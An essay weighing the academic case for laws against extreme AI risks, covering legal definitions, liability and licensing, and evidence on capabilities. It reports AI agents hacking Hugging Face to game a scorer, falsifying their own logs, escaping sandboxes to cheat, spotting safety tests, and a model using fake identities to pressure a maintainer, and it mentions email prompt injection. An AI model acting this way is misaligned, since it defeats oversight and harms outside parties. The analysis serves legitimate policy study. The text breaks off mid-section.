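# The academic case for legislation against extreme AI risks

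## What counts as an extreme AI risk, and what could a law do about it?

Since 2023 computer scientists, lawyers and economists have argued that some risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are so large that lawmakers should act before any harm occurs. In this debate, an extreme risk is a chance of mass death, the breakdown of critical systems, a lasting loss of human control over AI, or harm on a similar scale. Acting early would be an exception to the sensible approach legislators and courts often take to a new technology, which is to let it develop, see what goes wrong and then write rules to fit. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that responding to harms after the fact lets a society learn from them and adjust. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argue in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that with AI the lesson may come too late. They write that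 governments took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that "for AI, decades could be too long".

Most of the argument concerns foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. Developers train a foundation model on broad data, much of it text from the internet, and can then adapt it to many tasks. Training involves a very large number of arithmetic operations. The total, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is called the model's training compute and is a rough guide to how capable the model will be.

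Developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, so its abilities can surprise even them. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers and society intend. The reward signal used in training usually captures those goals imperfectly, and a system may learn to satisfy the signal without pursuing the intended goals. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop such a system.

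In economics, an externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people other than those doing it, such as factory smoke that harms the neighbours. If a company profits from a powerful model but strangers would bear most of the damage from an accident, the company has reason to spend less on safety than those strangers would want.

### The main works

Much of the later discussion builds on *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023). It proposed safety standards for the most capable models, a duty to register and report to government, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. The 24 authors worked in computer science, law, economics and policy. Some were employed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft and so helped write the case for regulating their own employers, though the authors add that being listed as an author does not imply agreement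 with every claim.

Two articles in the journal *Science* followed in the spring of 2024. *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, by a group of computer scientists and legal scholars (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), dealt with AI systems that nobody can safely test. Bengio and colleagues published the second article the following month. Its 25 authors are mostly computer scientists, but they include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They call it a consensus paper, and admit in the abstract that researchers do not agree on exactly how extreme risks arise or how to manage them.

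Legal scholars have proposed several ways to address extreme AI risks. Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, uses Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards, and sets out principles by which regulators could prepare for those AI might cause. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, want governments to regulate AI as a technology, from research and development onwards, as well as its particular uses. They open with an experiment in which researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a model that had cost Meta an estimated $5 million to train. The altered model then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus, though they concede that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a bioweapon. Rules for hospitals or employers would not address that kind of problem. Weil (2024),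 in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using the law of damages instead.

These works are less independent than they may appear, because some share authors. Gillian Hadfield co-wrote the white paper and both *Science* articles. Kolt wrote *Algorithmic Black Swans* and co-wrote the white paper and one of the *Science* articles. The works' agreement about the size of the danger should therefore count for less than if they had no authors in common. They differ quite sharply about remedies.

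### Four definitions of the harm

Texts differ a good deal on which harms a law should prevent. Bengio and colleagues describe the worst ones: mass loss of life, destruction of the biosphere, and "the marginalization or extinction of humanity", perhaps after people have irreversibly lost control of autonomous systems. They don't say how severe a harm must be to count as extreme. That hardly matters in a journal article, but an official deciding whether a company had broken the law would need a threshold.

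Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They are concerned with significant physical harm, or disruption of key functions of society, on a global scale. Their examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. Because of the word "could", a model may fall under the definition before anyone has shown it to be dangerous. In 2023 they thought no deployed model had yet reached this level, and advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

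Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow models, even deadly ones, from their definition of frontier AI. In one experiment, researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues reason that whoever builds such a tool intends the harm or can foresee it, so more targeted laws should cover these tools. They concede that their definition is too imprecise for a regulator to use, and suggest using a very large amount of training compute as an initial filter.

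The European Union's AI Act has its own category, "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, which are roughly what others call foundation models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage that precedes the binding articles, lists examples including major accidents, weapons, models that copy themselves, disinformation and discrimination.

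California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. Its definition of "catastrophic risk", copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, sets thresholds for deaths or injuries and for damage in dollars. The harm must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later modifications.

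| Text | Harm | Threshold | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Large-scale loss of life and of the biosphere; marginalisation or extinction of humanity; irreversible loss of control | None | Any line between extreme and merely serious harm |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Significant physical harm or disruption of key societal functions, by misuse or accident | "Global scale", with no figure | Narrow models, however dangerous |
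| EU AI Act, text from the European Commission | Significant impact on the EU market through the models' reach or through damage to health, safety, security, rights or society | None; the harm must be able to spread at scale | Risks from models well behind the most advanced; models in research or development before they reach the market |
| SB 53, text from AGORA | Death, serious injury or property damage from one incident of a listed kind | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Gradual harm; political and social harm; cyberattacks under human direction; lawful federal activity |

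Fifty-one serious injuries and no deaths would meet the threshold in California's SB 53, while Bengio and colleagues are concerned with human extinction. Evidence that a model could help to injure 51 people is not evidence that one could cause extinction, and dismissing the risk of extinction is not in itself a reason to oppose SB 53. The low figures suit a statute because a court can count the injured and add up the damage. But the academic argument for early action rests largely on harms that nobody could repair or pay for, so it applies only partly to a billion-dollar accident.

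The single-incident rule matters as much as the numerical thresholds. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) found that the risks in its survey tend to build up over time and rarely happen suddenly. Kolt worries about automated systems that slowly distort a society's values or weaken its political institutions. California's definition excludes these gradual harms. It also excludes help that a model gives a terrorist if the same information is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. That second exclusion brings the definition closer to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do without it.

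The European definition, by contrast, may be too broad. Uuk and colleagues started from it, selected 86 papers from an initial 1,781 documents, and sorted the risks in them into 13 categories, including loss of control, warfare, discrimination, environmental damage and harm to animals. They recorded which risks scholars discuss but did not judge how plausible those risks were, so a legislator can learn little from the length of the list about what is likely to happen. They also note that in finance "systemic risk" usually means the collapse of a whole financial system through linked failures, which is much narrower. A category this broad lets regulators respond to unexpected risks, but it doesn't help them decide whether to address self-copying models or biased ones first.

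### What the law could do

Ex ante rules apply before harm occurs. A licensing law, for example, would require a developer to get government permission before training or releasing a model, and other laws might require tests before release. Bengio and colleagues point to medicines, finance and nuclear energy as fields where government oversight already reduces risk. Curl and Rozenshtein think such rules are most valuable when a harm is hard to reverse or happens too fast for a remedy to arrive in time. But officials have to predict the harm, and because AI has so many uses, they may predict badly and restrict too much. Bengio and colleagues try to reduce this problem with requirements, here called if-then rules, that take effect only when AI reaches a stated capability and that relax if progress slows.

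Ex post rules apply after harm has occurred. The main one is liability, under which the injured party sues and a court orders the defendant to pay damages. Under a negligence standard, the defendant pays only if it was careless, while strict liability makes it pay for the harm it caused even if it was careful. A company that expects to pay will take precautions beforehand, which is why Curl and Rozenshtein describe tort law, the branch of law that covers most such claims, as partly preventive. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that liability addresses the externality directly by making developers bear the cost of the risks they create, and that it leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know the systems best.

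Liability has an obvious weakness in cases of very large harm. Weil calls a risk uninsurable when the harm would be so great that no court could enforce an award of damages, because the company would be bankrupt or the legal system would have stopped working. Weil proposes imposing punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Liability also places the initial burden on victims, who suffer the harm first and then have to seek compensation in courts that may be slow and expensive. Under ex ante rules, developers pay to comply and typically pass the expense on to customers.

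The most restrictive option is a ban. Cohen and colleagues would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and would strictly control the resources needed to make them. They worry most about systems that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do. They argue that such an agent would have an incentive to deceive its testers, so testing is unlikely to reveal the danger, and a licence that depended on test results would offer little protection.

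In practice these categories overlap. A licence with conditions that no developer can meet amounts to a ban. Weil also wants legislatures to require liability insurance that scales with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer who could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to self-insure could not deploy the model. Weil admits this is something of a hybrid.

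### The argument in four premises

The authors start from different disciplines and want different laws, but the case for legislation can be put as one argument:

Premise 1: Increasingly capable AI systems could cause harm on an extreme scale.

Premise 2: AI companies and current law will not prevent that harm.

Premise 3: Lawmakers are justified in acting although nobody knows how probable the harm is.

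Premise 4: Workable rules exist that would reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.

Conclusion: Legislatures should enact such rules before the harm occurs.

A critic needs to defeat only one premise to block the conclusion, but how strong each premise must be depends on the law. A duty to publish a safety plan is a comparatively small burden, and a legislator can defend it by arguing that extreme harm is plausible and companies disclose too little. A ban deprives society of whatever good the forbidden systems would have done, so its supporters need much stronger evidence of both the danger and the failure of milder rules. Ordinary damages avoid this difficulty because a court awards them only after an actual injury. But to set the punitive damages Weil proposes, a jury would have to estimate the size and probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil accepts this, but replies that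 every programme for reducing AI risk depends on some such estimate, and that a jury would at least have a real failure to examine.

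## Why do researchers think advanced AI could cause extreme harm?

Bengio and colleagues think developers may build AI systems that outperform people in many critical fields within this decade or the next, and they describe three ways this could lead to disaster. People could misuse the systems. The systems could pursue goals that nobody intended and gain enough resources to resist correction. Or people could hand over control voluntarily, because anyone who kept checking the systems' work would fall behind rivals who didn't. These risks are largely separate, so doubts about the second are not a reason to dismiss the first or the third.

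In 2024 much of this was extrapolation. The article's main example of growing autonomy was GPT-4, an OpenAI model that people had adapted to browse the web and carry out chemistry experiments. Researchers now have much better evidence, though more for some steps than for others. The broadest survey of this evidence is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Bengio chaired the report and also co-wrote the 2024 article, so the report is not a fully independent check on it.

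### No stop at the human level

Bengio and colleagues begin with the rapid growth in AI investment and efficiency. When they wrote, companies were tripling their investment in training the leading models every year. Chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective annually, and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these trends would give developers about ten times more effective computing power each year. The companies also had enough cash to make their latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger, which would take about four to six years if investment kept tripling annually.

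Researchers see no fundamental reason why AI progress should slow at the human level. By 2024, AI had already surpassed people at strategy games and at predicting how proteins fold. A company can also run an AI system faster than any person thinks, and in millions of copies. However, the games and protein results show only that AI can exceed human ability in narrow fields, and in 2024 it was still possible to think that it would not do so in general work.

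METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, has since tracked progress on longer and more varied work. It pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, records how long they take, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and on coding and optimisation tasks models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

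A model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for 27 hours. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, and that a two-hour task is one that a new hire with little background could finish in two hours. Someone who knew the project might be much quicker. The exact horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. The doubling time matters more to Bengio and colleagues' argument, which is about the pace of progress.

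Naam (2026) makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares forecasts based on METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the forecast horizons were 33 times longer than the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than the one in Google's. Models also did badly on METR's new tests of judgment. When METR asked them to design evaluations for its researchers, the staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train models most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so progress may be slower elsewhere.

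Bengio and colleagues also expected AI to speed up its own development. METR investigated this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though its staff would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. They had spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's version of an index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had run at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure was only 1.4 when METR included other developers'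 models.

METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers go faster.

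Researchers have observed rapid progress in AI and have seen it outperform skilled people on many well-specified tasks. AI has also begun to speed up AI research in at least one company, though people still direct the work. It remains an inference that the same will happen in every important field, including those that need judgment.

### Misuse

Misuse requires the least of the technology, because a person supplies the harmful goal. Bengio and colleagues fear that people could use AI for large-scale crime and terrorism, and that a few powerful actors could use it for automated warfare, customised mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance. Researchers have concentrated on biological weapons and cyberattacks, two dangers they can test.

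In biology, models have done well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, consists of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models of that spring, scored 43.8%.

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks chosen to resemble the stages of building a virus. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. About 5% of the first group and 7% of the second completed the central tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. This result is only slightly reassuring, because a trial of this size can easily miss a moderate effect when so few people in either group succeed, and the participants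 used models that are now well over a year old.

Specialised tools also pose a risk. Fattahi (2026) reports that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. The source is a briefing that summarises the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and shares its title. The figure doesn't measure how many people could turn one of these tools into a weapon, but it still matters to legislators because a law based on Anderljung and colleagues' definition of frontier AI would not cover such narrow tools.

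The evidence on computer attacks is stronger. Fattahi also reports that AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions without step-by-step instructions, have placed in the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions. Organisers design competition problems to be solvable, whereas real targets may not be. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a real company without being told to attack it, as described below. Such agents would presumably be at least as effective if an attacker told them to break in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists attackers' adoption of collectives of such agents among its lessons for security.

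AI's ability to break into computers has therefore been shown in real use as well as in tests. The evidence that AI could help someone carry out a biological attack still comes from tests, and their results conflict. Nobody has shown that AI would give an attacker the other things a mass-casualty attack requires, such as materials and a means of delivery.

### Goals that nobody intended

Bengio and colleagues describe two ways in which a well-meaning developer could produce a system with the wrong goals. First, the reward signal can be imperfect. If a company rewards a model whenever its program passes a set of automatic checks, the model may learn to get past the checks rather than to write good programs. Second, the training data never covers every situation the system will meet, so behaviour that worked in training may be harmful in a new situation.

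Researchers have seen the first problem, which they call reward hacking, many times. OpenAI describes it as common in both training and evaluations. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) explains how staff looked for it in the models' chains of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a task. METR concluded that the models knew users would not want them to cheat and cheated anyway. This rules out the innocent explanation that the models had simply misunderstood the task.

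The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions similar incidents at Anthropic, where agents escaped from sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them) in order to cheat. METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

This step of the argument is therefore well supported. But the systems in these cases were mostly pursuing a good score, which is far less alarming than pursuing power for its own sake. Whether the difference matters depends on what a system will do to get the score.

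Testing may not show in advance whether an AI system is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues warned that advanced systems might behave differently during evaluation, and Fattahi reports that models have since learned to distinguish safety tests from ordinary use. A model that can do this might pass a test and misbehave afterwards. Cohen and colleagues argue for a ban based on a stronger version of this concern.

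### The break-in at Hugging Face

A system with the wrong goal becomes much more dangerous if it gathers resources and prevents people from interfering. Bengio and colleagues argue that it might do both without wanting power for its own sake, because money, access and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. The strategies they list include winning people's trust, forming coalitions with other AI systems, breaking into computers and copying themselves across networks. In 2024 they could support this argument with theory and laboratory experiments. The incident of July 2026 is the best real-world evidence so far.

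OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. The designers hadn't realised that some tasks were impossible because the weakness could not be used that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

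These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They inferred the agents' motives from their chains of thought, so words such as "believed" and "wanted" are shorthand for what the agents wrote. Agents with impossible tasks wanted to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. They soon found a way to produce the required data without doing the work, but believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

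The agents also organised themselves. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) recounts that one agent handed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget. The successor gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. The agents had recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

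At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed to falsify some entries. All the falsifications they found were small trials. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary under the same title, adds that the agents seemed motivated to deceive the scorer and only rarely to deceive people. A person who later relied on a falsified record would be misled in either case.

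The agents' behavior was close to the mechanism that Bengio and colleagues predicted. They formed a coalition, acquired access that nobody had given them and tried to defeat a form of oversight, all as means to a trivial end. However, the investigators do not describe agents copying themselves across the internet to survive, and agents that sacrificed their own runs don't much resemble the self-preserving AI that people usually imagine. The attack dwindled on July 12, when many of the runs ended for reasons the investigators could not determine, and it stopped the next day as Hugging Face cut off access.

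The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had so much material that they relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read it. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which are the two things one would most like to know. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so the behaviour was probably not just a reaction to an unfamiliar situation.

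There is also evidence of AI manipulating people. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic admitted that, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, its model Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real person who maintained a software project into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

So the strategies are no longer hypothetical, though both cases began as tests. Researchers still have to infer that a system could pursue them well enough to defeat a determined human response. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

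### Handing over control

The third route to extreme harm could happen without anyone planning it. Bengio and colleagues argue that as AI systems become faster and cheaper than people, companies, governments and armies may feel forced to use them widely and to cut back on human checks of the systems' decisions. Any organisation that kept these expensive checks would lose to competitors that dropped them. Even if each organisation made a reasonable decision for itself, together they could leave AI systems in critical roles from which they would be hard to remove.

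There are signs of the early stages of this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Tens of thousands of agents can do more than any staff can monitor. Even the independent investigators, who were not competing with anybody, had little choice but to delegate their reading to AI. Anthropic justified its redactions by saying the material could help its rivals, which shows that competition affects at least what companies disclose.

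None of this amounts to an irreversible loss of control. A company that delegates too much can hire more people or turn the agents off if it notices in time. There is no precedent for the last part of the argument, in which millions of such decisions become impossible to undo and humanity is marginalised or dies out. Bengio and colleagues reach it by reasoning about systems far more capable than those they could study. They say it could happen but do not estimate how likely it is.

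### AI as a normal technology

The best-known alternative account is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they see it as similar to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from the adoption of those products. Methods can improve very fast, but adoption depends on how quickly human institutions change, which is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous and the law is strict.

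They also distinguish capability from power. An AI system might be brilliant at planning and still control nothing, because people decide what it may do. They argue that a system would have to prove reliable in less important decisions long before anyone let it make important ones. Engineers can also limit its access, monitor it and build in ways to stop it, whether or not its goals are right.

To prevent misuse, they would put most of the defence downstream, where an attack would do its damage. A model that writes an email can't distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but an email provider can see suspicious links and thousands of identical messages, so it is better placed to stop the fraud. Software companies can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

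Some of the evidence from 2026 fits this account well. Naam's comparison suggests a wide gap between benchmarks and daily work. The models also did poorly on judgment, as one would expect if the hardest parts of many jobs are those that nobody can score automatically. At Hugging Face, the target finally shut the attackers out, which is a downstream defence. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor, responding to METR's November results, welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

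Other evidence counts against the argument that slow adoption will limit the harm from AI. Slow adoption protects the public from a technology only if the danger comes with adoption. OpenAI's agents did their damage during an internal test, and the main model involved was an internal one, so the damage didn't depend on other organizations adopting the technology. AI research is also unusual in that the people who invent the methods are the first to use them, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that they start using them soon after inventing them. Decades of delay elsewhere in the economy would not slow their work much.

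The two sides disagree less about control than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend limited access and close monitoring, and an advocate of regulation would say that OpenAI needed more of both. The incident shows that one of the leading developers had not applied these methods well enough to contain its agents or to learn promptly what they were doing, but it doesn't show that the methods fail when applied properly. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to cause this kind of lapse, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect pressure from customers, courts and regulators to correct it before much depends on the systems. Downstream defences also work much better against some threats than others. A software company can often fix a weakness within days, but nobody can make people immune to a new disease that fast.

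### Risk compared with what?

An earlier objection concerned how to measure the danger from misuse. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and other researchers discussed models that anyone can download and alter. They argued that researchers have to measure such a model's marginal risk, meaning how much more it helps a criminal than search engines, textbooks and other software do, rather than only show that it can help.

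Kapoor and colleagues' method for assessing misuse risk starts by specifying the threat. The researcher then works out how serious the threat is without the model and how good existing defences are, looks for evidence of how much risk the model adds, asks how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of these steps. For instance, a study might report that a model gave out information about pathogens without checking whether the same information was easy to find online.

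This was a good criticism of much of the research at the time, and researchers have since taken it seriously. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which included a comparison group of internet users, is the kind of study the critics wanted. Its result was reassuring, as the results of such comparisons sometimes are.

Marginal risk has two weaknesses as a guide for legislators. First, if researchers compare each new model with the models already available, a series of small increases in risk can pass without objection even though the total is large. Researchers can avoid this by using a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without any such model. Second, marginal risk suits misuse far better than loss of control. Existing tools such as search engines don't form coalitions with each other to pass a test, so there is no obvious baseline for the agents at Hugging Face. Comparing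 the agents with human hackers, who often break into companies, would measure the damage but leave out the fact that nobody had decided to attack.

### Do extreme risks distract from present harms?

Some critics object mainly to the attention this reasoning receives. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender have long argued that talk of superintelligence serves the companies that sell AI and distracts from the people existing systems already harm. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, contends that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Companies apply the term to translation, chess programs, protein prediction, chatbots and software said to recognise criminals by their faces. Bender sees this grouping as part of the marketing, because it suggests a single technology that can do everything.

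The warning is useful for anyone drafting a law, because success in one of these fields proves little about another. Bengio and colleagues themselves use progress in games and protein folding as a sign of what general systems might do. But their argument concerns a fairly specific class of systems, general models that can act on their own, and it doesn't depend on the phrase "artificial intelligence".

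Gebru and Bender responded to the 2026 hacking incident in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, a September article that tells readers not to fall for AI companies' hype. They describe the incident as essentially a security failure and say that the phrase "rogue model" shifts blame from the maker to the product. They have a point, since OpenAI chose the test, built the containment and ran the agents. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of them joined an attack they had recognised as outside their task. A legislator can accept both explanations. If the company was at fault, legislators have a reason to hold it responsible, so Gebru and Bender's account may support regulating developers at least as well as the account they reject.

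Bengio and colleagues reply to the broader complaint by saying that addressing present and future harms "is not a question of either/or". They acknowledge that misinformation and discrimination by algorithms are already here, and argue that present and emerging risks often have similar mechanisms and solutions. Reward hacking, for example, is already a nuisance to programmers whose models game their tests, and research into preventing it could also help with much more capable systems. The overlap is only partial, however. A rule against biased hiring software would do nothing about pathogens, and a legislature has limited time and a limited budget for inspectors. When it has to choose, supporters of rules against extreme risks still need to show that the danger is serious enough to deserve some of that time and money.

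## Why might companies and existing law fail to prevent it?

Kolt argues that AI companies won't be careful enough on their own, even though none of them wants its model to help someone start an epidemic. Kolt gives two reasons: developers are competing too hard to be cautious, and other people would suffer most of the harm from a disaster.

### The race, and who pays for it

A few for-profit companies do most of the leading AI research, and they are under strong pressure to be first. OpenAI took a clear lead in language models with GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, and Google, DeepMind and Meta hurried to catch up. Safety work uses money and staff that could go into improving the product. It can also make the product worse, since a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests will probably refuse some harmless ones. Kolt calls this brinkmanship. A company that holds back its best system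 may lose customers and prestige to a bolder one, so the companies most willing to take risks could come to lead the field.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two companies sell similar models and would earn $100 million each. Proper safety work costs a company $20 million and delays its release. If only one company skips the work, it releases first and earns $130 million, while its rival earns $70 million. Each company that skips the work also creates a 10% chance of an accident. An accident would make the public lose trust in the whole industry and cost each company $250 million. Each careless company therefore adds $25 million to the expected losses of both.

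| Expected profit, $ million | B pays for safety | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays for safety** | A 80, B 80 | A 25, B 105 |
| **A cuts safety** | A 105, B 25 | A 50, B 50 |

Whatever B does, A expects to earn $25 million more by cutting safety work, and the same is true for B. Both therefore cut it, and each expects to earn $50 million instead of the $80 million it could have expected if both had done the work. Promising each other to pay for safety would not help much, because each company would still gain by breaking the promise. A law could help by making the expected penalty for cutting safety work more than $25 million. Both companies would then do the work, and both would be richer.

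In this example, only competition keeps companies from doing the safety work, since a company without a rival would pay $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $25 million. But suppose an accident would also cost people outside the industry $2 billion. One careless company then imposes an expected loss of $200 million on them, which the table doesn't include. If safety work cost $30 million, even a company with no rival would skip it. This loss to outsiders is the externality in Kolt's argument, and ending the race would not remove it.

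Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, and their customers might pay more for a safer product. If carelessness drove away enough of a company's customers, cutting back on safety would no longer be profitable. Kolt doubts that customers can enforce safety this way, giving the example of AI tools that write software. Programmers often can't judge how secure the code is, so they have little reason to pay extra for a safer tool. The people who later use the software suffer most from its flaws, although they never chose the tool. They may be unable to show which company was at fault, and each may have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

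### When a law would have to act

With small changes, this argument would apply to many polluting industries. Anderljung and colleagues describe three more problems that make frontier AI harder to regulate than most products.

An AI model's capabilities can surprise even its developer. Average performance improves fairly smoothly with more computing power and data, but particular skills may improve suddenly. Several language models seemed to gain the ability to unscramble words or answer questions in Farsi this way, though researchers dispute how real such jumps are. Nobody can test a general model on every task it might perform, and its abilities can grow after release as users train it on new data, connect it to other software or find better ways to prompt it. For example, telling a model to reason step by step made it much better at some problems. A law that required only one check before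 release would therefore miss some dangers. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to assess the risks before release and again when they learn something significant about what the model can do.

Developers also struggle to prevent misuse of a model after deployment. People keep finding prompts that get around its safeguards. An attacker can even hide instructions in an ordinary-looking email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send the attacker the user's private data. Developers have to keep watching for such tricks and repairing their safeguards, so a law would have to apply for as long as people use the model.

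The third problem is that models spread. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, but running a finished copy was much cheaper. Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave access to researchers who applied. Within a week people had posted it on several websites, against Meta's terms. The next month researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Anderljung and colleagues warn that such cases may not be typical, and regard open release as valuable for many models. But a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied, and may discover only afterwards that the model was dangerous. A thief could also take a model before its release. To prevent dangerous models from spreading, a law has to apply during development, while the developer still has the only copy.

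The attack on Hugging Face is another reason for regulation to start early. It came out of an internal test, so a law that applied only once a company put a model on sale would have applied too late.

### Laws about particular uses

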